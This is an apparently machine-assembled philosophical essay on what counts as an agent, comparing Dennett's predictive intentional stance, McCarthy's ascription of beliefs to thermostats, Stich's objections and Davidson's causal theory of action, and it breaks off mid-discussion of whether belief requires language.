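# What counts as an agent: predictive usefulness against requirements of belief, consciousness and goals

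## What it means to call something an agent

An agent is an entity that acts, rather than one that things merely happen to. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates the difference with a person who raises an arm to reach a book at the top of a bookcase. If the arm goes up because someone else lifts the wrist, or because of a muscle spasm, the person has not acted, even if the arm follows the same path. Philosophers, biologists, psychologists and computer scientists have all tried to say what makes the difference, and they disagree about which things other than people can act. In everyday speech, people say that a thermostat tries to keep the room warm, a company wants its rival gone, or an ideology looks for converts. Whether any of these descriptions is literally true depends on what something needs in order to be an agent.

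### Two definitions

In the loosest use of the word, anything that brings about a change is an agent, including acid when it corrodes metal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* observes that things in causal relations can be said to act on one another, so agents in this sense are virtually everywhere. This sense is too broad to help settle what counts as an agent.

A more useful broad definition takes agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) finds roughly this idea in biology, philosophy and the study of complex systems, and splits it into four conditions, drawn largely from a 2009 paper by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. A system must meet all four to have agency. First, it must have a boundary between itself and its surroundings. Second, it must be the source of its own actions. A bird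 flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball does not, because the energy came from the ball and its operator. Third, it must have a goal or norm that regulates how it interacts with its surroundings. Fourth, it must adjust its outputs to its inputs according to that goal.

None of these conditions mentions a mind, though other versions of the broad definition come closer. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) reports a general consensus that agents act independently in pursuit of goals, with disagreement mainly about how much intentionality, purposiveness and autonomy this requires. Its own version, "functional agency", also requires the system to represent how its actions relate to outcomes and to adapt when that relation changes. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car, which has a model of how steering and braking affect its position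 and speed, and drives differently when conditions change.

Philosophers usually mean something narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a standard conception, whose modern form goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, on which agency is the capacity for intentional action. An agent can also act unintentionally. If you turn on a light and thereby alert a burglar whose presence you had not suspected, alerting the burglar counts as your action, but only because the same event was intentional under another description, "turning on the light". Some philosophers prefer to say that there were two actions and that the intentional one generated the other. On both views, unintentional action depends on intentional action, so something that cannot act intentionally cannot act at all. The standard conception also ties acting intentionally closely to acting for a reason,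 but leaves open what that consists in. The best-known answer, the causal theory of action, is that the agent's mental states cause the action in the right way.

How much this narrower definition excludes is unsettled. In *Intentional agency*, O'Brien (2019) at first requires only that an intentional agent produce purposeful behaviour and that its intentional states (states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires) help to generate, guide and explain that behaviour. A bee gathering nectar seems to meet these requirements, if its registering of nearby nectar counts as an intentional state. But O'Brien sees reason to doubt that the bee is an intentional agent if it keeps trying to fly at the nectar despite abundant evidence that a barrier makes it unreachable, and so adds further conditions. The creature must be able to behave flexibly when it meets an obstacle, which requires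 desires, or something like them, and rational revision of its information. It must also have some independence from the desires that biology or a designer gave it.

A cat that stops stalking a pigeon when a large dog appears plausibly passes the test. The cat need not think of the dog as a reason to retreat, whereas a child might think that she should leave an apple alone because it belongs to her friend. O'Brien would still put the cat and the child in one category, and treat those that can recognise reasons as a subspecies within it. The case for leaving out the bee is largely that a class running from insects to adult humans would support few interesting generalisations. That is a respectable reason to draw a line somewhere, but it concerns how useful the class is for theory rather than anything discovered about bees.

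The two definitions also have opposite difficulties. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, notes that philosophers have tended to take human intentional action as their paradigm, which makes it hard to give a positive account of simpler forms of agency. Someone who starts from control and feedback has to explain what a person has that a regulator lacks. Some disputes about whether a thermostat is an agent are therefore only about which definition to use. Others arise because people who accept the standard definition still disagree about what it takes to have a belief.

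### Belief, desire, representation and consciousness

Philosophers use "belief" to mean the attitude of regarding something as true, which need not involve conviction or reflection. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) gives the example of Sydney, who walked to the fridge because Sydney believed there was beer in it and wanted one. The belief explains the action only together with the desire, since someone who believed the same thing but didn't want a beer would not have gone to get one.

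There are two main accounts of what it is to have such a belief. Representationalists hold that the believer has an internal representation with the content "there is beer in the fridge", which plays the right role in reasoning and action. Dispositionalists hold that believing is a matter of actual and potential behaviour, whatever produces it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the difference with Rudolfo, an imaginary alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Nobody knows what is in Rudolfo's head, but it still seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points, and dispositionalists see no need to look inside first.

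If Nora desires tea, she will typically make some, find the thought of it pleasant, and keep thinking about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory treats only the tendency to act as essential. In its simplest form, an organism desires an outcome if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. This definition is too broad, since a woman who tends to stutter would then desire to stutter. The usual revision is that the organism must be disposed to take whatever actions it *believes* are likely to bring the outcome about. A thermostat is disposed to bring a room to 20 degrees, and under the simple definition little except the word "organism" keeps it from having a desire to do so. Under the revised definition, it would also need beliefs.

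A representation is a part of a system that stands for something else, often outside the system. When you see a cab coming and step back from the kerb, a common explanation is that some state inside you stands for the cab and guides your movement. Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists constraints that most theories accept. One is that a representation can be wrong, as when you step back from a cab that is not there. Many theorists add that a representation must be *for* something that uses it. A forester can work out a tree's age from the rings in its stump, but nothing in the tree uses the rings as a record of its age.

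An intentional state is any state that is about something. The term has misled many newcomers, because it has no special connection with intending. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* gives the example of admiring Sherlock Holmes, which one can do without planning to do anything. One can also admire Holmes even though he doesn't exist, whereas kissing him would require him to be real. Many writers treat "intentional state" and "mental representation" as equivalent, but it helps to distinguish them here, because a dispositionalist can accept that Rudolfo has a belief about football without accepting that anything in his head represents a field goal.

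An entity is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that entity, and a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. In *Consciousness*, Sergent and de Vignemont (2026) give the example of seeing the blueness of the ocean. Following the philosopher Ned Block, they distinguish this felt quality from access consciousness, which is the availability of a state for reasoning, speech and the voluntary control of action. Researchers dispute whether one can occur without the other. If it can, a machine could in principle have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness, and a theory that makes consciousness a condition of agency has to specify which kind it requires.

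### Being an agent and being described as one

Asking whether something is an agent can mean asking what features make it one, or asking when we are justified in describing it as one. People often confuse these questions, and the answers can differ. A patient who is awake but completely paralysed may be deciding what to think about, and so may be an agent on most accounts, but the people at the bedside have no evidence for saying so. Conversely, a child who sees a toy car swerve around the furniture has good grounds to say that the car is avoiding the chairs, but is wrong if an older brother in the next room is steering it by remote control.

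"Justified" is also ambiguous. It can mean that a way of talking is convenient, or that there is evidence it is literally true. A mechanic who says that an engine doesn't want to start in the cold is justified in the first sense, because everyone understands what to expect, but that isn't evidence that the engine really wants something.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on agency, most defenders of the causal theory hold that ascribing mental states to an agent is appropriate only if it has the right internal states with the right contents. Whether we are justified in ascribing them then depends on the evidence. Some say that we may ascribe such states to an animal when doing so best explains its behaviour, but it can be hard to tell when that is so, because an explanation in terms of a drive, which represents nothing, sometimes works as well as one in terms of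 a desire. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. On this approach, predictive success settles both whether the system has those states and whether we are justified in ascribing them. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) goes further and proposes to stop searching for inherent properties of agents and to study which modelling strategies work.

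Two people can agree on every observation of a thermostat and on how best to predict it, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. One thinks it is an agent if describing it as one is useful for prediction, while the other thinks this usefulness is at most evidence of agency.

### Four test cases

A traditional wall thermostat is a useful first example because we know exactly how it works. It contains a bimetal strip, made of two thin layers of different metals, such as brass and steel, bonded face to face. For each degree Celsius of warming, brass lengthens by about 19 millionths of its length and steel by about 12. Because the bonded layers cannot slide past each other, the strip curves, with the brass on the outside of the bend. One end of the strip is fixed to the housing and the other carries an electrical contact. In a cold room, this contact touches a second one, current flows,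 and the heater runs. As the room warms, the strip bends until the contacts separate and the heater stops. When the room cools, the strip straightens until the contacts meet and the heater starts again. Setting the dial to 20 degrees only sets how far the strip must bend before the contacts separate.

This is negative feedback, and engineers call the chosen temperature the set-point. *Agency* (2024), a paper in the *Journal of General Psychology*, treats set-points as goals. But it also defines agency as action aimed at goals that the agent has selected, and a person selected this one by turning the dial. It is also an open question whether the curve of the strip represents the temperature. Unlike a tree ring, the curve is part of a system in which something else, the switch, responds to it. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that much of the classic literature counted thermostats as believers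 only on a sufficiently dispositionalist view of belief or in a derivative sense.

A company with a board is a harder case because its parts are already agents. Suppose seven directors vote four to three to close a factory, and managers then dismiss the workers and sell the machinery. We say the company closed the factory, although three directors opposed the closure and none of the seven carried it out. The vote counts as the company's decision because the company has rules about who may decide and how. These rules distinguish it from two friends carrying a sofa, who act together without forming a group that is itself an agent. Philosophers disagree about whether a company's agency is anything more than the agency of its members, and whether a group can literally have beliefs and desires.

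The word "egregore" comes from occult writing and refers to a supposed entity that arises from a group's shared thought and conduct and seems to have aims of its own. For example, a political movement's slogans might drift over several years toward whatever wins recruits and embarrasses doubters, though no leader planned this and many members privately dislike the result. An observer might say that the movement is protecting itself. But the movement has no board and no rule for what counts as its decision, so one can doubt whether it is a single thing that could have an aim.

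An agent's environment is whatever lies outside the boundary drawn around the agent and exchanges signals with it. For the thermostat, this includes the air in the room, the heater, the weather, an open window and the householder. Agent and environment act on each other, although we normally think only of the agent as acting. The thermostat switches the heater, and the room warms or cools the strip. People sometimes talk about environments as if they were agents, as when sailors call a sea treacherous or investors say that a market punished them. The thermostat's environment also contains at least one undoubted agent, the householder, so it is unclear whether the environment as a whole does anything or only some of its contents do.

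### Four positions

The predictive view, which owes most to Dennett, is that a thing is an agent if we can reliably predict what it does by treating it as a rational holder of beliefs and desires. Defenders of the causal view hold that an agent must really have such states, and that they must cause its behaviour in the right way. Others hold that agency requires phenomenal consciousness, because nothing without it has real beliefs or desires. The biological view is that an agent is a living thing that regulates its exchanges with its surroundings to keep itself alive, whether or not it mentally represents that goal.

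## Agency as a description that predicts behaviour

The best-known defence of the predictive view is Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). The paper is about what it takes to be a believer, but if an agent is something that acts on its beliefs and desires, a theory of which things have them also covers most of what it takes to be an agent.

### Three ways to predict

One way to predict what an object will do is to find out what it is made of and what is acting on it, then apply the laws of physics. Dennett calls this the physical stance. A chemist takes it toward an unfamiliar material, and a cook takes it when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In principle it works for everything, but for most complicated objects nobody could carry out the calculation.

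In the design stance, you ignore the physics and assume that the object has a certain design and will behave as designed. You can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The same method works for hearts and kidneys. It fails when the object breaks or is put in conditions its design doesn't cover. If you pump the clock full of liquid helium, to use Dennett's example, you have to go back to physics.

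The intentional stance also leaves out the details of the design and treats the object as a rational believer. This is riskier, because you assume that the object acts rationally as well as working as designed, but you need to know very little about it.

### The strategy step by step

Dennett's usual example is a chess computer. Suppose the computer could take your knight, but doing so would let you win a rook a few moves later. To predict its move, you first treat it as a rational agent. Next, you work out what it ought to believe, given its situation and purpose: where the pieces stand, how they move, and what would follow if it took the knight. Then you work out what it ought to want, which is to checkmate you and, to help it do that, to keep its rook. Finally, you predict that it will make the move that best serves those desires given those beliefs, so it will leave the knight alone.

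You could have reached the same prediction from the design stance by working through the program's instructions, or from the physical stance by tracing currents through the circuits. The first would take a very long time, and the second is impossible in practice.

The strategy often narrows the options without identifying a single move. In a typical chess position, Dennett says, there are many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen with anything to be said for them. Predicting people is much the same. You may be able to predict with great confidence that a politician will side with the unions against his party, even though you can't predict the exact words of his speech.

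Predictions of this kind depend on what a system "ought" to believe and want, and Dennett offers some working rules. His rule for beliefs is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. If a man watched someone load a gun, we assume he knows it is loaded, and we would need an extraordinary story to accept that he doesn't. We don't assume he knows the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers in the room, although he could easily have counted, because he has no interest in it. The rule gives people slightly too many beliefs, since everyone forgets things, and it gives them no false ones. Dennett answers that a false belief needs a special explanation, which will consist mostly of true beliefs. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool rightly believes that he is sitting in a bar, that the stool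 is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it.

The rule for attributing desires starts with a short list that needs no further justification, such as survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. You then add desires for whatever the system believes to be a good means to those ends. Language makes much more specific desires possible. Nobody could work out from a man's silent behaviour that he wants a two-egg mushroom omelette with a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy, but he can say so. You begin by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and lower your estimate as the evidence requires.

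### From people to lightning

The strategy works on people almost all the time, and Dennett thinks we use it so constantly that we fail to notice how much it tells us. It also works on other mammals, and hunters use it to design better traps. He then applies it to simpler things. A clam that believes there is danger will keep its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. A thermostat turns off the boiler when it believes the room has reached the desired temperature. In places with late spring storms, people should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking the second-best, so the way to protect a water pump is to make a better path more obvious to the lightning.

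Dennett admits that this collection mixes serious descriptions with useful metaphors and perhaps frauds. He thinks that trying to separate the things that really have beliefs from those we merely find it handy to describe that way would either never end or end only by decree. He starts instead from the fact that the strategy works at least a little on all of them. He proposes that anything whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" by the strategy is an intentional system, and is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He argues that this standard excludes a lectern that "wants" to stay where it is.

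The requirement that a description yield many predictions matters for simple systems. Ascribing desires to lightning yields roughly one prediction, while ascribing them to a neighbour yields thousands, including what she'll buy, how she'll vote and whether she'll duck if you throw a ball at her. The one prediction about lightning is that it will tend to follow the path that conducts best. Dennett doesn't say how many predictions are enough, but he treats the difference between the thermostat and the neighbour as a very large difference of degree.

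### Realist and interpretationist

Philosophers had tended to think about belief in one of two ways, which Dennett calls realism and interpretationism. According to realism, asking whether someone has a particular belief is like asking whether she has a particular virus. There is a fact about what is inside her, and outsiders make better or worse guesses at it. According to interpretationism, it is like asking whether she has style or talent, and the answer depends partly on who is asking and what interests them.

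Dennett thinks realism and interpretationism about belief are both partly right. He agrees with realists that beliefs are objective phenomena. But he also agrees with interpretationists that we can detect beliefs only by adopting the intentional stance, and can confirm that they exist only by checking how well it predicts. These views are compatible because we choose whether to adopt the stance, but our choice doesn't determine whether it succeeds. Similarly, anyone can predict a man's career from the hour of his birth. If such predictions kept coming true for some people, that would be a remarkable fact about them, and we could call them "astrological systems", though no such people are known.

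Dennett develops an objection to this that Robert Nozick had suggested. In the thought experiment, Martians are so intelligent that we are to them as thermostats are to engineers. They can predict everything we do from the motions of our particles, including the closing figure of the Dow Jones index days in advance, and they never need to treat anyone as having beliefs. If having beliefs means being predictable from the intentional stance, we seem to be believers for each other but not for the Martians. We would then have beliefs only because other people are not intelligent enough to predict us as the Martians do.

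Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing a real regularity in the world. Suppose they watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, and they predict exactly how his finger will move as he dials and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But he could have dialled with another finger or sent a colleague to place the order, and the effect on the market would have been the same. The indefinitely many ways of ordering 500 shares have nothing physical in common that sets them apart from everything else. The Martians miss the regularity if they don't see that these are all ways of doing the same thing.

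He then has one of the Martians compete with a human at prediction. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer her kitchen telephone. She greets someone as "dear", asks whether he is bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after calculating every turn of the car's journey, including how it will avoid a collision by slowing at a junction. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, because she knows nothing about the junction.

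Dennett points out a flaw in the story, which is that a Martian who bets against a human is already treating the human as a being with beliefs and a desire to win. From this he also concludes that beings that observe, predict and communicate can't avoid taking the intentional stance toward themselves, though the contest doesn't depend on that conclusion. A clever enough Martian could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had used another finger, or if the car had taken another road, and so discover which differences have no effect on the outcome. This isn't an objection to Dennett, because the Martian would then have found the regularity he says is there. The thought experiment shows that a complete list of correct physical predictions can leave out a true generalisation. It doesn't settle whether that generalisation is about beliefs in the usual sense of the word.

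### Real patterns and useful fictions

Dennett's *True Believers* treats successful prediction as all there is to believing, but his earlier writing gave readers some reason to think he regarded beliefs as convenient fictions. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of a paper from the early 1980s, quotes him as describing beliefs as "idealized fictions" in a method for predicting action. Stich also quotes an earlier passage in which Dennett says that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not they can have thoughts or desires. On that earlier account, the success of the stance left open whether the computer really believed anything.

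In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) tried to say more exactly what kind of reality beliefs have. He had long compared them to centres of gravity. Engineers refer to centres of gravity constantly and get the right answers, although a centre of gravity is not a particle that you could find by cutting an object open. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions and another that they are perfectly real, and each took this as a reason to reject Dennett's view. Dennett replies with another abstract point, the centre of the smallest sphere that contains every sock he has ever lost. It is as well defined as a centre of gravity, but no science has any use for it. We call the centre of gravity real and ignore the sock centre because only the centre of gravity helps to describe real forces.

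Dennett explains what makes a pattern real using six pictures, each made up of ten rows of ninety dots. Every row started with ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, which produced five black bars. A computer then changed some of the dots at random, a few in one picture and so many in another that the bars disappeared. You could send any of these pictures to a friend by listing all 900 dots, which takes 900 bits, one for each choice between black and white. For a picture with few errors, it is much shorter to describe the bars and list the exceptions. By Dennett's test, a pattern exists in some data if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone ever finds that description.

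The number of bits saved depends on how many dots are wrong. If a random quarter of them are wrong, the best possible code needs about 730 bits on average, plus a few to describe the bars. If a random half are wrong, no code can be expected to do better than 900 bits, and the bars are no longer there. So the test has a definite result that doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight, although what we notice depends on our senses and interests. Most of us would see no pattern in the same dots written out as a string of digits.

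Dennett uses the Game of Life, devised by the mathematician John Conway, to connect patterns of dots to minds. The game has a grid of cells, each of which is on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off or stays off. That rule is the entire physics of the grid, and anyone who applies it patiently can predict the grid's future without error. But after a few minutes people stop talking about cells and start talking about "gliders", small shapes that travel across the grid, and "eaters", which destroy them. They are now using something like the design stance, and their predictions are quicker but can go wrong if stray debris drifts in.

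You could, in principle, build a computer out of gliders and eaters and run a chess program on it. You could then predict the grid by calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks, or by working out White's best move. The second method will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly. But it saves so much work that, by the test of the shorter description, the chess player is a real pattern in the cells. Dennett thinks we save just as much work when we predict that a man will duck if we throw a brick at him.

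On Dennett's mild realism, someone who knew all the physics would still lose a true and economical description of what happens if they stopped talking about beliefs. If agency were only a useful fiction, that person would lose nothing, because talk of beliefs would only make up for ignorance. Dennett also holds that the patterns we describe as beliefs have effects. A sign reading "Free Lunch" in a restaurant window will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, because more passers-by in New York will come to believe that lunch is free. Changing the sign's colour or lettering would make less difference than changing what it means to the people who see it.

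Dennett's realism is mild because he allows that two conflicting patterns can be equally real. Suppose Brown and Jones have different theories of what their acquaintance Ella believes and wants. Both theories predict her behaviour well, and each sometimes succeeds where the other fails. Then Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett denies that this shows Brown understood her and Jones didn't. Jones can treat his mistake as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. If their records are equally good over the long run, Dennett thinks no deeper fact makes one of them right about what Ella really believed.

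Many people will find this hard to accept about a suicide. It matters less for deciding whether something is an agent, because Brown and Jones agree that Ella is a believer even though they disagree about what she wants. The greater difficulty is that Dennett never settled how realist his view was. At the end of the paper he declines to say whether it is a kind of realism or instrumentalism (the position that such descriptions are only tools for prediction), because he thinks the view is clearer than the labels. *Really Real Patterns* (2022) finds the extent of his realism still unclear three decades later. It proposes a stricter test, under which a physical system contains a pattern to the extent that a short program could translate the system's states into that pattern.

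### What a thermostat can believe

The computer scientist John McCarthy ascribed beliefs to a thermostat in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), two years before Dennett's *True Believers* and in more detail. McCarthy considers such an ascription legitimate when it expresses the same information about a machine as it would about a person, and useful when it helps us understand, predict or repair the machine.

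McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to a thermostat that leaves the heat as it is when the room is within a degree of the setting: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, and that it is OK. The goal he ascribes to it is that the room should be OK. He ascribes nothing else, so the thermostat has no opinion about whether the heat is on, about the weather, or about who won the battle of Waterloo, and it doesn't believe that it has beliefs. It also doesn't understand the concept of being too cold, because the words "the room is too cold" belong to our language.

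McCarthy grants that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat to understand it, and admits that he chose the example partly to provoke. But he sees some modest benefits in describing it this way. Thermostats measure temperature in many different ways, and the description in terms of beliefs stays the same whichever one is used. It can also help with repairs. When the upstairs of his house became too hot, he could ask whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. The actual cause was a stuck valve.

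Ascribing beliefs is more useful for complicated machines, even when we have the complete program. We may not be able to observe the program's state, and a full simulation might run a billion times too slowly. If a shared computer won't run someone's job, an engineer may find the fault faster by asking whether the system believes the user has used up his quota than by reading the code. McCarthy says these reasons all concern the limits of our knowledge. By themselves, they support the usefulness of ascribing beliefs more than the truth of those ascriptions.

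McCarthy argues that these limits are not merely human weaknesses. Suppose the Game of Life contained robots made of cells, which knew the rule of their world and its exact starting state. They could replay its history, but only more slowly than it happened, so they would never catch up with the present. No general shortcut could help them, because a robot that had one could predict its own next action and then do something else. McCarthy claims, though he admits he can't prove it, that a robot that had to compete or cooperate with the others would need to ascribe beliefs and purposes to them. Nozick's Martians avoid this problem only because they calculate from outside the world they predict.

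McCarthy also worries more than Dennett about which beliefs to ascribe. He thinks the beliefs should be fairly consistent and should change sensibly as new information comes in, and the machine should mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. We should also ascribe as few beliefs as will account for the behaviour, so a stone that does nothing gets none. A car is more complicated than a thermostat, but it is hard to think of anything a car believes, so complexity is not the test. By these standards, McCarthy thinks Dennett is too generous in ascribing beliefs to chess programs. The programs of the 1970s had beliefs about particular positions but almost none about chess in general, which was one reason they played badly.

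However, Dennett is the less willing of the two to attribute beliefs to the thermostat. He points out that you could disconnect the same control mechanism from the boiler and use it to regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so it hardly has beliefs about temperature. At most, it believes that something is too much one way or the other. But suppose we give it an eye that can recognise shivering people, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December. Suppose we also let it choose its fuel and buy from the cheapest reliable dealer. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs without rebuilding, and its states become more definitely about the heat in this room. Eventually we can't think of any other setting in which it would work.

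Dennett's test for belief is whether ascribing beliefs to a system predicts its behaviour, and critics complain that this ignores what goes on inside the system. He replies that a system must have a very complicated organisation to be predictable in as many ways as a person is. Once the test is met, we can interpret some of the system's inner states as representations, though he sees no point at which real representation suddenly begins. He thinks science must settle separately whether the brain contains a sentence-like state for each belief we ascribe. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought it must. Dennett expected some loose version of the idea to prove correct, but held that the beliefs would be real even if it didn't.

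### Stich's objection

If the strategy ascribes the beliefs that a rational agent ought to have, it is unclear what it can tell us about people, who are often irrational. Stich gives the example of an astronaut who sets his controls wrongly and sends his craft into a spin. He may have made a mistake working out the setting by hand because the computer was down, or he may have known that a nearby asteroid was pulling on the craft but forgotten to allow for it. Both explanations are ordinary, and in both he fails to draw the right conclusion from what he believes. An ideally rational astronaut couldn't make that mistake. Desires raise the same difficulty, as when Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives but still wants the bar at the checkout.

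Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings. One, which he calls the hard line, is that belief-talk really does break down when people are irrational. When a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or wanted something unexpected. If the failures continue, we give up the intentional stance and look for a fault in the design, as we sometimes do with the insane. Stich thinks this misdescribes what we do. When a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, he supposes that the boy isn't very good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is trying to cheat him.

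Dennett defends the hard line partly by arguing that evolution has designed us to believe what we ought to believe. Stich answers that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which need not be true. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to avoid all similar-looking food, even if most of it is harmless. An invalid habit of reasoning can also give the right answer most of the time in familiar conditions. Stich adds that if irrational beliefs made no sense, neither would the large body of psychological research on people's mistakes in reasoning.

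The soft line treats perfect rationality only as a starting point. In *True Believers*, Dennett recommends beginning with the ideal and revising downward. In another passage that Stich quotes, he accepts that we correct our ascriptions using what we have learned about how people really think, but insists that this knowledge is added to a framework of rationality. He had earlier been uncomfortable with the idea, comparing a theory of belief that permits some level of error to a version of chess whose rules allow a certain number of illegal moves.

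Stich prefers the soft line but thinks it still uses the wrong standard. On his account, we measure other people against ourselves and ask which belief of ours would be most like theirs. This explains why an arithmetical slip gives us no trouble, since we all make them, while a bizarre mistake makes us wonder whether the person has the belief at all. He also doubts there is any general answer to what a creature ought to believe. When a fly passes a frog, for example, it is unclear whether the frog should believe that there is an insect on its right, that there is food there, or only that something tasty will arrive if it flicks its tongue.

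The objection seriously damages the hard line but does much less damage to the predictive view. If we predict the boy's change-giving better by supposing that he believes two plausible things and adds them up badly, a defender of that view can simply adopt the better description. In the terms of Dennett's later work on patterns, one observer may dismiss the boy's mistakes as noise, while another notices that he goes wrong whenever he has to carry a digit, and so finds a further pattern. But the defender has to give up the idea that we can work out which beliefs to ascribe from rationality alone. *True Believers* offers another way out for the hardest cases, such as self-deception, where Dennett says that there may be no fact about exactly what a person believes. That is plausible of a man who half-knows that his wife is unfaithful, but not of the astronaut, who has written the wrong number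 on a pad and believes that it is the right one.

Stich's second objection concerns a case Dennett himself imagined, in which we discover that some "people" are organic puppets that Martians operate by remote control. Dennett agreed that this discovery would upset our beliefs about who is a believer and a moral agent. Stich asks why it should, since the puppets would be just as predictable from the intentional stance as before. Dennett could answer that the predictions succeed only because of the Martians, who are the real believers. But then we need to know what produces the behaviour as well as how well we can predict it.

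## Agency as action caused by beliefs and desires

On the causal view, an agent's own beliefs and desires must cause what it does. The remote-controlled puppets are not agents because their movements come from the Martians' beliefs and desires instead of their own. Donald Davidson gave the view its modern form in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* describes the view as possibly the most widely accepted theory of intentional action.

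### Reasons as causes

A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and believes that loosening his hold would do this. He opens his hand and the man falls. Davidson calls the desire and the belief together the climber's primary reason. They rationalise his action, meaning that they show what counted in its favour from his point of view, however wicked it was.

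If he also frightened some crows that he hadn't noticed, that was his action too, just as alerting the burglar was yours. On Davidson's theory, an event is an action if, under at least one description, the agent's belief and desire rationalise and cause it.

The argument for requiring causation is that people often have reasons they don't act on. Suppose a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the man's weight, but also wants to oblige him when he calls for more slack. Either desire, with the matching belief, would make sense of the climber opening his hand. But he may have acted on only one of them, and a jury would want to know which. Davidson thought the reason the climber acted on had to be the one that caused his hand to open.

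This is the best argument for the causal view. It is also a problem for anyone who infers beliefs and desires from what a rational climber ought to have, since both reasons predict the same movement. One reply is to ask what the climber would have done in other circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Mary, who has two possible reasons to eat asparagus, that it is delicious and that it is healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it tasted bad, but not if it was unhealthy, then health was her reason. Philosophers who think that reasons explain actions by giving their purpose, without being causes, can use this test to identify which reason she acted on.

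The test doesn't always work. Suppose the climber let go only to oblige the man, but would have given in to his other motive a moment later if the man hadn't called. Then he would have let go without the call, so by the test obliging wasn't his reason, although it was. Davidson's theory gives the right answer here, because it depends on which desire actually caused him to let go.

Before Davidson, many philosophers influenced by Wittgenstein denied that reasons could be causes. A. I. Melden argued that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that an intention is not independent of the action, since a driver intentionally signals a turn only if the driver intends to signal one. Davidson replied that this argument confuses events with descriptions of them. For example, a burn can be described as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but the sun is still its cause.

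### Deviant causal chains

Davidson himself showed that causation by the right belief and desire isn't enough for intentional action. In his example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of a man he is holding on a rope, and believes that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought of letting the man fall so unnerves him that his hand goes slack. His desire and belief have caused exactly the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he didn't let go intentionally. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain.

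One repair adds an intention between the reason and the movement. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that you can want clean teeth and believe that only a dentist can clean them, but you won't go to the dentist until you intend to. Davidson later agreed that intentions are more than beliefs and desires. The unnerved climber never formed an intention to let go, so the revised theory correctly implies that his letting go was not an action. But an intention could unnerve him too. He might decide to let go on the count of three and be so horrified by his decision that he loses his grip at "one".

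Alfred Mele therefore required the intention to be the proximate cause of the movement, with nothing like an attack of nerves in between. This helps, but even in ordinary action, events in the brain and spinal cord come between the intention and the movement, so we still need to know which of these events are acceptable.

A more promising repair is to consider what happens during the movement. A man who is letting go on purpose will open his hand wider if the rope turns out to be sticky, and will do something else if he notices that a safety latch fastens the rope to his hips. A hand that has merely gone slack makes neither adjustment. In an influential discussion of deviance, Harry Frankfurt concluded that the agent must guide an action while it is happening.

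Even if a movement depends on the details of a person's intention, it may not be an intentional action. Christopher Peacocke imagined a scientist who stimulates a patient's nerves so that the patient's body moves just as the patient intends. Peacocke denied that these movements are the patient's intentional actions, because the patient doesn't originate them. If an implant did the same job automatically, most people would probably say that the patient was acting. The difference seems to be that the scientist decides each time whether to cooperate. Davidson doubted that anyone could state exactly what the right kind of causation is.

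Requiring guidance also makes it harder to exclude simple machines. A thermostat corrects changes in the room's temperature, while the climber's slack hand corrects nothing. On this view, if a thermostat isn't an agent, that must be because it has no beliefs or desires.

### Does belief require language?

In "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), Davidson argued that only creatures with a language have beliefs. The later paper discusses the philosopher Norman Malcolm's example of a dog chasing a cat toward an oak. The cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a maple, but the dog barks at the oak. It seems natural to say the dog believes the cat went up the oak.

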